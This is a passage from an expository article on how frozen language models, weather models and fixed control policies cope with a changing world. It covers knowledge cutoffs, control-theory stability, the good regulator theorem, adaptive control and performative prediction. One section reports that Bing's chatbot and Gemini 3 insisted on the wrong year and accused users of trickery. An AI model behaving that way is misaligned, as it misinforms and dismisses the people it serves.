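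Dai and colleagues argue that reasoning does suffer. When they gave models the article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. They concluded that the models' internal representations were out of date. However, the questions differed from year to year, so the later ones may have been harder. Across all the models, accuracy also began to fall faster around September 2021, although their cutoffs were years apart. This shared date suggests a cause other than each model's age. Dai and colleagues suspect that training collections contain too much text from before then.

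Lazaridou and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same questions about 2009 news articles to two models, one with training data ending in 2008 and the other with training data ending in 2009. Their scores were identical. However, a one-year gap is short, and nobody seems to have run the same test with a current model and a gap of several years. So far, the evidence that fixed models' knowledge goes out of date is much stronger than the evidence that they reason worse about new facts.

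A missing fact can still lead to a wrong answer on a question that needs reasoning. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. The model's steps were reasonable, but it applied older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign of doubt.

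In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how much newer data helps. They trained six open-weight models further on web pages from after their cutoffs, then gave the original and updated versions the same questions from Dai's collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the updated versions scored an average of 0.043 higher on events after the cutoff, and the gain was larger for questions closer to the present. But they also gained 0.027 on events before the cutoff, so only about 0.016 is specific to the later period. This probably underestimates the effect of staleness, because the new pages were educational texts, which report only some of the news.

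### Stated and effective cutoffs

All these tests depend on knowing when a model's training data end, but developers' stated cutoffs are only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that developers publish a cutoff to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff. The safe limit is the release date, provided the weights stay fixed afterwards and nobody adds newer facts to the system prompt.

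A model's useful knowledge often ends earlier than its newest training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose text each model predicted best. Models whose training data included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 had an effective cutoff of March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in 2019.

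"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" found that a model's knowledge can match an earlier date than its stated cutoff, and traced this mismatch to the way developers collect text. A new crawl of the web picks up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ by a few words. The model is then trained on many old versions of an article and only one new one, so it learns the outdated information more strongly. For example, a dozen copies of an article may still say that a minister who left in 2022 is in office.

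Pęzik and colleagues looked for cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about unpredictable events reported between 2021 and 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. They then used a statistical method to find the dates when answer quality dropped.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 (partial), December 2024 |
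| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 (partial), May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, was 1.25 for the period before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The first drop may mean that its developer added only selected data from the middle period. It could also reflect caution, because the share of questions the model declined rose from 29% to 47% at the same point. After the second drop, the model declined 95% of questions. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the test declined only 13% of questions after its own drop and answered most of the rest wrongly, which is worse for a user who doesn't know the answer.

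Developers have since moved their cutoffs forward. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of forecasting tests that begins on 1 March 2026, lists stated cutoffs of 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8 and May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the tests began, these cutoffs were therefore between two weeks and about ten months old. It is harder to know how far the models' effective cutoffs lag behind the stated ones.

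### Models mistaken about the date

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot where he could see the new *Avatar* film. It replied that the film was not out yet and that the year was 2022, and when he objected, it told him he was wrong. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described on X how Gemini 3 had denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it with fake evidence. He had forgotten to switch on its search tool, and once he did, the model found the date and acknowledged it.

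Unless the date is in its input, a frozen model has to estimate it from its training data, and the estimate tends to be too early. People keep writing about any given month for years, so the last months before the cutoff are thinly covered when training ends. Most people also use the model months after the cutoff. The best estimate would therefore be some time after the training data end, but training on ordinary text does not teach the model to make that adjustment.

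Models' statements about their own cutoffs are also unreliable. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, about two years before its measured drop in accuracy. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so gpt-oss may have learned the date from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

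Stubbornness probably has a different cause. Developers train assistants not to accept every false claim a user makes, and a model that operates as if the year were 2024 treats a news report from 2025 as fake. Putting the date in the system prompt is easy and prevents most of these mistakes, but it does not give the model information about the events it missed.

### Weather models with fixed weights

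A frozen system can work well even when its inputs change by the hour, as weather forecasting shows. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, was trained on reconstructions of the world's weather between 1979 and 2017. Its weights stay fixed, but for each forecast it takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, reaching a ten-day forecast in forty steps. In tests on later weather, it beat the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

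GraphCast's developers also tested how much the model's age mattered by training four versions on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then running them all on the weather of 2021. The oldest version could still compete with the European forecast. More recent data improved the results, which the developers thought might be because it captured recent weather trends. But the newer versions also had up to three more years of data in total, so some of the gain may have come from having more data rather than more recent data.

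GenCast, which DeepMind published in 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts instead of one. DeepMind trained it on data up to 2018, and it beat the European Centre's equivalent system on 97% of measures for 2019. DeepMind also released a version of GraphCast with additional training on the European Centre's operational data from 2016 to 2021, so it could start from the measurements forecasters have in real time.

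Google Flu Trends also had fixed parameters and live input, and it failed within a few years. Its parameters had to capture a link between flu and Google searches that depended on the design of a website, whereas GraphCast's had to capture the movement of air, which followed the same physical laws in 2021 as in 1979. GraphCast was also trained on 39 years of weather, while the Basel network that broke down was trained on only one. A warming climate will bring more conditions outside even that 39-year record, so occasional retraining is still sensible.

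### Other tasks that decay little

Some language model abilities also stay stable over time. In the test by Lazaridou and colleagues, accuracy held up on questions about a supplied article because the answer was in the input and the rules of English had not changed. When Öncel and colleagues trained their six models on newer web pages, the average score on thirteen tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge moved by no more than 0.01. This suggests those abilities had not gone stale, since newer data should otherwise have improved them.

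Scores can also stay flat because they were low to begin with. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested three models without web search on 500 questions about the results of scientific papers from before and after each model's cutoff. Scores on open-ended questions barely changed. Scores on yes-or-no questions rose slightly, but on those from before the cutoffs the models had scored only 47% to 49%, about the same as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, where the models had done much better than chance, all three scores fell by 3 to 10 percentage points.

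## Whether a fixed policy in a changing environment is unstable

A model that loses ten points of accuracy in two years is stale, but not necessarily unstable. Stability depends on whether an error dies out, persists or leads to a larger one. The accuracy losses in the previous section therefore don't support the claim that a system optimising toward a past state of its environment is bound to become unstable. That claim belongs to control theory, where a "policy" is the rule that turns a system's observations into actions.

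### Three kinds of failure

Let x be the distance between a quantity and its resting value, such as how many degrees too warm a room is. The resting point x = 0 is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that x always stays within ε after any disturbance smaller than δ. If x also returns to zero, engineers call the point asymptotically stable. A marble is stable at the bottom of a bowl but not on top of an upturned one. The definition doesn't require the resting point to be desirable.

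A system is unstable when its error grows. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, each sound comes back louder until the speakers howl. The heater with a constant output, described earlier, had a constant error instead. It left the room too cold, at 15 °C, but that temperature was stable because the room would return to it even after someone had left the door open for a minute.

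A thermostat can also hold a flat at exactly 23 °C because last year's tenant liked it warm, although this year's tenants want 18 °C. Measuring the temperature more often won't reveal that the target is out of date, since the reading matches the setting, and a better controller would only hold the wrong temperature more closely. If "optimising toward a past state" means pursuing an old target, it describes this failure, which involves no instability.

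Errors can also grow without the system being unstable. If the sea erodes a coast by a metre every year, a printed map is off by one metre after a year and ten metres after ten years. The error grows because the coast keeps receding, not because earlier error causes more. Most of the performance losses that researchers have measured by testing language models on later news are of this kind.

### A fixed rule that observes

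A simple example is one quantity that changes in steps:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

Here a describes what the environment does to a deviation that nobody corrects, and u is the correction. Suppose a designer measures a = 1.1, so that uncorrected deviations grow by 10% a step, and fixes the rule u = −k·x with k = 1. In other words, the controller observes the deviation and pushes back by the same amount. Putting the rule into the equation gives:

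x(t+1) = (a − k)·x(t)

Every step therefore multiplies the deviation by a − k. When a = 1.1, this factor is 0.1, so a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.1 and then to 0.01. Next, the environment changes while the rule stays fixed.

| Value of a | Multiplier with the fixed rule | A deviation of 1 after ten steps | The same deviation with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 2.6 |
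| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 357 |
| 2.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 2,656 |

The rule works as long as the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which means a must be between 0 and 2. From its original value, a can rise by 0.9 or fall by 1.1 before the rule fails, and these distances are called robustness margins. At a = 2.2, deviations grow by 20% a step. Choosing a different k moves the range but doesn't widen it.

Performance gets worse well before the rule fails. If something pushes x up by 1 at every step, x settles at 1/(1 − (a − k)), which is about 1.1 when a = 1.1 and 5 when a = 1.8. Deviations that grow larger and fade more slowly give an operator some warning, but there would be no warning if a jumps suddenly.

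Real equipment also limits how large a correction the controller can make. If the limit is 1, then at a = 1.1 the controller can bring back any deviation below 10, because a deviation of 10 grows by 1 in a step and the correction removes exactly 1. At a = 1.8, it can only bring back deviations below 1.25. The resting point is stable in both cases, but after a disturbance of 2, the system can return to it at a = 1.1, while at a = 1.8 the deviation keeps growing.

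How quickly the environment changes can also matter. Suppose two quantities, x and y, follow one of two patterns at each step. In the first, x becomes twice the old value of y, and y becomes zero. In the second, y becomes twice the old value of x, and x becomes zero. Either pattern alone brings both quantities to zero within two steps. But if the patterns alternate at every step, starting with the second pattern and x at 1, the nonzero value goes 2, 4, 8 and so on. A fixed rule that passes its tests in each condition separately may therefore fail when conditions switch quickly.

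### A plan that does not observe

Now suppose the designer knows that the environment stays at exactly a = 1.1 and works out every correction in advance. The designer assumes that x starts at 5, so the plan applies a correction of −5.5 in the first step and nothing afterwards. If x really starts at 5.01, the extra 0.01 is never corrected and grows by 10% a step. After 50 steps the error is 0.01 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 1.17, and after 100 steps it is about 138.

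The plan fails even though the environment has not changed. The fixed rule removes the same error within a few steps with k = 1, although the best value would be 1.1. Observation is enough to stabilise the system here without learning. GraphCast, the weather model with fixed weights, also benefits from observation. Errors can grow within a ten-day forecast, but every new forecast starts from fresh measurements.

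A plan without observation can also be safe if the environment damps errors. At a = 0.9, an initial error of 0.01 falls to about 0.00005 in 50 steps with no correction. A printed tide table needs no observations, because its errors don't affect the tides.

### The good regulator theorem

Thobani documents in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics often cite two mathematical results as proof that a successful agent needs an internal model of the world. If they were right, a system in a changing world would seem to need a changing model, and therefore to need to keep learning.

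The older result is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator sees S perfectly. Its aim is to make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

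Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes picks an action leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. If it instead always picked the action leading to whichever outcome is already more common overall, the probabilities would be more uneven and the entropy lower. For example, moving from 50–50 to 75–25 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.81. A regulator that mixes outcomes in the same state is therefore not optimal.

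An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regarded this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes one action for each state of the system. Its action R is then a function of the state S, which is all they meant by calling the regulator a "model" of the system.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, said the theorem's original paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, not every good one, and what it calls a "model" can contain no information about the system. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and it counts as a model because its angle is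 a function of the hole's position, though a constant one.

Low entropy also has little to do with good results. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that keeps a room at 350 °F (177 °C) with near certainty, so the temperature is predictable but useless.

In the comments on that explanation, readers argued about whether the theorem applies to ordinary thermostats. One objected that a room thermostat measures the outcome, the room's temperature, not the weather outside. The rule u = −k·x works the same way. Conant and Ashby thought much of their reasoning also held for control by error, but they considered this method inferior because an error has to occur before the controller can respond. Their example of acting earlier was a cow in icy air, which starts producing more heat when its skin senses the cold, before its blood has cooled.

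Conant and Ashby made only one remark that comes close to the claim that a regulator must keep learning. After the proof, they added that if the statistics of S change slowly, the best regulator will need "a time-varying model". This is not always true, because the best rule may stay the same when the statistics change. For example, a regulator that can produce the same outcome in every state should do so however common each state is.

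The frequencies of different conditions matter when no single outcome is always available. Suppose a building cannot get above 18 °C on cold days or below 22 °C on hot ones, while on mild days the regulator can choose either temperature. To make the temperature as predictable as possible, it should choose 18 °C on mild days if cold days outnumber hot ones, and 22 °C if hot days outnumber cold ones. A regulator built in a cold decade may then need to behave differently in a hot one. But a fixed rule could produce this change in behaviour by counting the cold and hot days of the past year and using the count to choose the temperature on mild days.

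### When a regulator must store a model

Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. In his version, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary, receives more data that determine which decision it faces, and then acts.

A doctor examines a patient on Monday and may keep only a short note. On Friday she learns which decision she has to make, such as whether to operate or which drug to prescribe. Wentworth's result requires that her decisions be optimal, that the information arrive at separate times, and that the note be as short as possible. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that any two different sets of beliefs about the patient would lead to a different choice in at least one of them.

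Under these assumptions, the note must contain exactly the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions, given what the doctor saw on Monday. Less information would make some decision she might face worse, and more would waste space. The note is a model in a much fuller sense than the fixed putter is. However, the doctor can use the same method to write a different note for every patient, so she can store the new information the theorem requires without changing how she processes it.

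### The internal model principle

Control theorists developed a stricter result in the 1970s, called the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that a controller can exactly cancel a class of outside signals only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For constant signals, the copy is an integrator, which keeps a running total, and for a regular wave, it is an oscillator of the same frequency.

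With the rule u = −x and a = 1.1, the earlier constant push of 1 at every step left x at about 1.1. An integrator removes this remaining deviation by keeping a total z of all past deviations and using the rule u = −x − 0.2z. The total can stop changing only when x is zero. It settles at z = 5, where 0.2z cancels the push. If the push rises to 3, z climbs to 15 and the controller returns x to zero again without being given the push's strength.

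The integrator removes the constant error but makes the system somewhat less robust. At a = 1.8, deviations no longer die out with the integrator, but they still do with the simpler rule.

The total z changes during use, while the parameters 1 and 0.2 stay fixed. In this respect, z is like the notes that an AI agent stores outside its weights. So the principle can require a system's memory to keep changing, but not its parameters. If we called z a parameter, every factory controller with an integrator would count as a learning system.

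Integral control needs no calibration, as Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulation without calibration*, but to cancel more complex signals, a controller must contain an exact generator of them. If an oscillator cancels a disturbance that repeats every 24 hours, and the disturbance's cycle lengthens to 25 hours, an error returns and keeps rising and falling. In a linear system like the one above, this error will not grow without limit, because an outside signal doesn't affect the multiplier. An outdated model of outside disturbances therefore causes a lasting error, while a change in how the environment responds to corrections can cause instability.

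Sepulchre and colleagues doubt that a variable environment always has a true setting to calibrate a controller to. They suggest regulating only the timing of particular events, such as when a pendulum passes through its lowest point, instead of the whole movement. They acknowledge that no theory of this approach exists yet.

Thobani lists four assumptions behind a more general version of the principle. The environment's state determines the states of the controller and of the thing it controls. The controller's states over time reveal the environment's initial state. The whole system reaches a set of good states and remains there. Finally, once the system is in that set, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.

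This last assumption makes the principle a poor argument for constant coupling, because it describes a controller that no longer uses new information as long as everything goes well. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result by describing such a controller as holding beliefs that change as the environment changes but never depend on what the controller observes. The environment in this theory also follows one fixed law, so the process that produces the signals stays the same even when the signals vary.

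Thobani objects that even these conditions admit things nobody would call models. In one of his examples, a bicycle's suspension spring shortens or lengthens with the height of the ground, on terrain that eventually levels out. The spring satisfies the formal criteria, but nobody can run it on its own to predict the road ahead. He argues that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use.

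### Models in the eye of an observer

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the earlier assumptions. It starts with a "good set" of states, such as all states in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some non-empty collection of joint states of agent and environment, and the two never leave that collection once they are in it.

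They then prove that this holds exactly when an observer can treat the agent as having beliefs about its environment that stay consistent and imply that its goal is met. The observer finds what the agent "believes" in a given state by listing all the environment states that occur with that agent state in the collection. Since the agent and environment never leave the collection, the belief corresponding to the agent's new state is still true after the next step.

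This covers every good regulator, but some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that everything is as it should be never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases and stress that the model belongs to the observer's description as much as to the agent.

Their definition is weaker than stability. At a = 2.2, the rule with k = 1 qualifies as a good regulator if x starts at exactly zero, because x then stays there. The slightest push would move x away from zero, but the definition covers pushes only if the description of the environment includes them.

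The agent in this theorem uses a fixed function to turn its old state and new input into its next state, so the theorem cannot show that the agent must learn by changing the function itself. Wentworth's result, the internal model principle and the original theorem cannot show this either. They concern what a regulator must do or store to succeed, and a frozen system with enough memory can meet all their requirements.

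### The X-15 accident

Changing the parameters can solve a real problem. In thin air, an aircraft's control surfaces have little effect, so the controller has to move them a long way, and in dense air the same movement is far too strong. Let b be the strength of their effect:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

With a = 1.1 and b = 0.1, the controller needs k = 10 to get a multiplier of 0.1. If the aircraft descends until b = 0.23 and k is still 10, the multiplier becomes 1.1 − 2.3 = −1.2. Each correction now overshoots, producing a larger deviation in the opposite direction. Since control surfaces can move only so far, the swings may stop growing at some size and continue indefinitely, which engineers call a limit cycle.

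Adaptive control is meant to prevent this by adjusting the gain, k, during flight. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at more than six times the speed of sound. Two of the three aircraft let the pilot select the gain, while the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that set it automatically. The X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

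Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the trouble to an onboard experiment, not the controller. The experiment's motor began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Warning lights came on, but ground control kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*.

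After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, moving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed it.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to enter limit cycles when its gain was near the maximum. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. The accident is therefore good evidence that an adaptive controller can destroy an aircraft that has just recovered from a spin, but not that adaptation caused the original loss of control. Engineers did not abandon adaptive control after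 the accident. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's.

### How learning can drive a stable system unstable

By the early 1980s, stability proofs existed for adaptive control, but they assumed that the designer's equations left out nothing important. In practice, the equations usually omit some of the ways real machines bend, vibrate and respond with small delays. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) examined the effect of such omissions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

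They found that the standard algorithms contained "infinite-gain operators", parts of the loop that can turn a limited input into an unlimited output. A regular wave at the wrong frequency in the command signal, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output, could make the controller raise its gain without limit. The rising gain would eventually excite fast vibrations that the equations had left out, making the system unstable.

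A simplified example shows how such a drift can happen. Suppose the controller in the first equation starts with a = 1.1 and k = 1, and learns by raising k after every step by a tenth of the squared deviation. The rationale is that large deviations suggest the corrections are too weak. Suppose also that random disturbances of about 0.1 keep hitting x. Because a square is never negative, disturbances in either direction raise k. At first k rises by about 0.001 a step. In fewer than a thousand steps, on average, it passes 2.1, where the multiplier falls below −1. Deviations then start to grow, which makes k rise even faster. The environment never changed, and a fixed k = 1 would have worked indefinitely.

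Specialists argued for years about the work of Rohrs and colleagues, and the journal printed the 1985 paper with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Sepulchre and colleagues conclude from the field's history that adaptation has reduced robustness instead of providing it.

One remedy is to limit how far learning can go. In the simplified example, capping k at 1.5 would keep the multiplier at −0.4 or above, so the drift would be harmless. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a more sophisticated boundary on the adaptive parameter and presents it as a solution to the robustness problem for linear systems whose internal states the controller can measure. Many systems do not meet those conditions. A boundary also limits how much environmental change the controller can follow, so a designer has to decide in advance which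 values are safe.

### When instability is inevitable

A fixed policy becomes unstable if its errors feed back into later errors and the change in how the environment responds to its actions exceeds the policy's robustness margin for long enough. Even then, the damage may be contained because equipment reaches its limits or an operator switches the system off.

Instability is inevitable only if the change is also certain to exceed the margin. Suppose a goes up or down at random by 0.01 at each step, starting from 1.1. It will eventually leave the range between 0 and 2, after 9,900 steps on average. It may come back, but it will spend longer and longer periods outside, during which even a tiny disturbance grows enormously. Every fixed k tolerates a range only 2 wide, so instability is inevitable for this kind of rule in such an environment.

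But an environment can keep changing forever within fixed limits. If a varies between 0.5 and 1.5, however irregularly, the multiplier in the one-quantity example stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Deviations then at least halve at every step, so the fixed rule remains stable. The claim also fails if the environment damps errors by itself, or if the system's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. Mistakes usually have no such effect when a language model answers separate questions from different users, but they do when an agent acts on the results of its own earlier actions.

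If the target is the only thing out of date, the system can remain stable indefinitely, at least while the environment does not react to it in ways that change the feedback loop. This may be worse for the people affected than instability, because people soon notice a controller that swings wildly, while a thermostat can hold last year's temperature for years if nobody questions the setting.

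## When the system changes the environment it was trained on

A deployed model can itself cause drift. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and congest it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions "performative" and works out when retraining on the resulting data brings a model into balance with its environment and when it makes the errors grow.

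Economists noticed the problem long before machine learning. A survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so invalidates itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that some forecast can still come true after publication, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

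### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model's influence with a "distribution map", D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that would arise if people used the model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning D is constant, because the data don't depend on the model. The theory assumes that the map itself never changes, so it leaves out drift from other causes.

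Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a measure of the model's error on a data point Z. A stable point θ_S satisfies:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal point θ_O satisfies a slightly different condition:

θ_O = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

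Here the optimal model is the candidate with the lowest error when each is tested on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q when the published forecast of heads is q. A forecast of 0.75 is stable, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. Its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 overstates the chance of heads, which is then only about 0.77, but its average squared error is about 0.183. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased, and therefore easier to predict.

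Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to "learning", or fitting the data as they are. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A developer can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check, since those data don't show what would happen under a different model.

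### When repeated retraining converges

Suppose an agency forecasts the yearly percentage change in the price of a crop. The actual change averages 10 + e·θ, where θ is the forecast and e is the strength of its influence. The agency retrains every year by setting the new forecast to the average outcome under the old one:

θ(t+1) = 10 + e·θ(t)

The stable point is 10/(1 − e), which is also optimal here if the forecast affects only the average outcome, not the spread around it.

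With e = 0.5, the forecast partly fulfils itself, perhaps because traders who expect a rise buy early and push the price up. The forecast starts at 10, and retraining moves it to 15, then 17.5, and on towards 20, halving the remaining distance each time.

With e = −1.2, the forecast defeats itself. Farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the extra supply brings the price down.

| Times retrained | Forecast | Average outcome | Error |
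|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 1 | −2 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 12.4 | −4.88 | 17.28 |
| 3 | −4.88 | 15.86 | 20.74 |

Each new forecast fits the previous year's data perfectly but does worse than the forecast before it. A model frozen at 10 would be wrong by 12 every year, which is bad but better than retraining. A model frozen at the stable point, about 4.55, would be correct on average. Retraining reaches that point only if it starts there, because each step multiplies the distance from it by −1.2. In practice, the amount of farmland would limit the swings.

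The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the furthest the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into another. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. The curvature, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum. When the loss bends more sharply, the same change in the data shifts the minimum less.

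In the proof, a one-unit change in the parameters moves the data by at most ε, so the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ. Because the curvature is at least γ, the minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and repeated retraining brings them to the same point. For the squared error (y − θ)², β and γ are both 2, so β/γ is 1. Retraining the crop forecast therefore converges when e is between −1 and 1.

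Retraining may never converge if the condition fails or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness. Perdomo and colleagues construct an example for each case. A stable point may also not exist. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

But retraining can also converge when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation based on real records of 18,357 people, in which loan applicants altered three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer to a bank's model. Retraining in small steps converged when these features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change. None of the difficulty levels tested met the theorem's condition for this kind of retraining, including those where it converged. The researchers assumed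 how applicants would respond instead of observing it, so the simulation can't show whether retraining converges at real banks.

### Live data as a record of the system's own influence

A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions more prominently. Suppose the actual watch time is 10% of what the video would get on quality alone plus 90% of what the platform predicted. On quality alone, video A would get 8 minutes and video B would get 4, but the first model predicts 2 minutes for A and 10 for B.

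Users then watch A for 2.6 minutes and B for 9.4. Each prediction is off by only 0.6 minutes, so the model looks accurate on live data even though it ranks the worse video first. The data are current, but they mostly reflect the platform's choices about what to display. Showing some users the videos in random order would give better evidence of video quality.

Retraining slowly corrects the ranking in this example. Each round removes 10% of the remaining error, so A overtakes B after eleven rounds, whereas a frozen model would keep B on top.

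Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that this kind of recovery can happen even when the model's influence is very strong. He assumes that the average outcome for an item x is

a·f*(x) + b·h(x)

where h is the deployed model's prediction and f* is the "stable signal", the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The constants a and b set the strength of each. Hardt lets the mix of items or users change with each deployment, as long as none disappears altogether.

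Without any safeguard, retraining diverges if b is above 1. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength δ, each round of retraining on squared error gives

new h = (a·f* + b·h) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ, and settles at a·f*/(1 + δ − b). For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 1.5, predictions grow without limit when δ is 0. When δ is 1, they settle at 1.6 minutes for A and 0.8 for B, which is the correct order but only a fifth of the true quality.

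That is good enough for ranking videos, but not for forecasting prices. For the crop with e = −1.2, a penalty of δ = 1 would stop the swings, but it would hold the forecast at about 3.1% while the price rose by 6.25%.

Hardt offers another method that suits the crop better. The forecasts 10, −2 and 12.4 changed by −12 and then by 14.4. Dividing 14.4 by −12 gives e = −1.2. The agency can then calculate the stable point, 10/2.2, and publish a forecast of 4.55 after only two rounds of retraining. The method needs enough data to make chance variation negligible, and it can fail if farmers respond differently from one year to the next.

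Hardt's result on ranking also depends on the model influencing every item equally. Suppose the platform's prediction has a weight of 0.9 for video A and 0.96 for video B, perhaps because B's title attracts more clicks. Without a penalty, B settles at 0.4/(1 − 0.96) = 10 minutes, above A's 8. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences. Retraining still converges, but no longer to a ranking by quality. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how strong these influences are on a real platform.

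### Training on a model's own output

Language models influence their successors' training data, because people publish text that the models write and developers collect it from the web. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls the resulting damage "model collapse". Models trained on such text first lose rare material from the original data, and later their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to those data.

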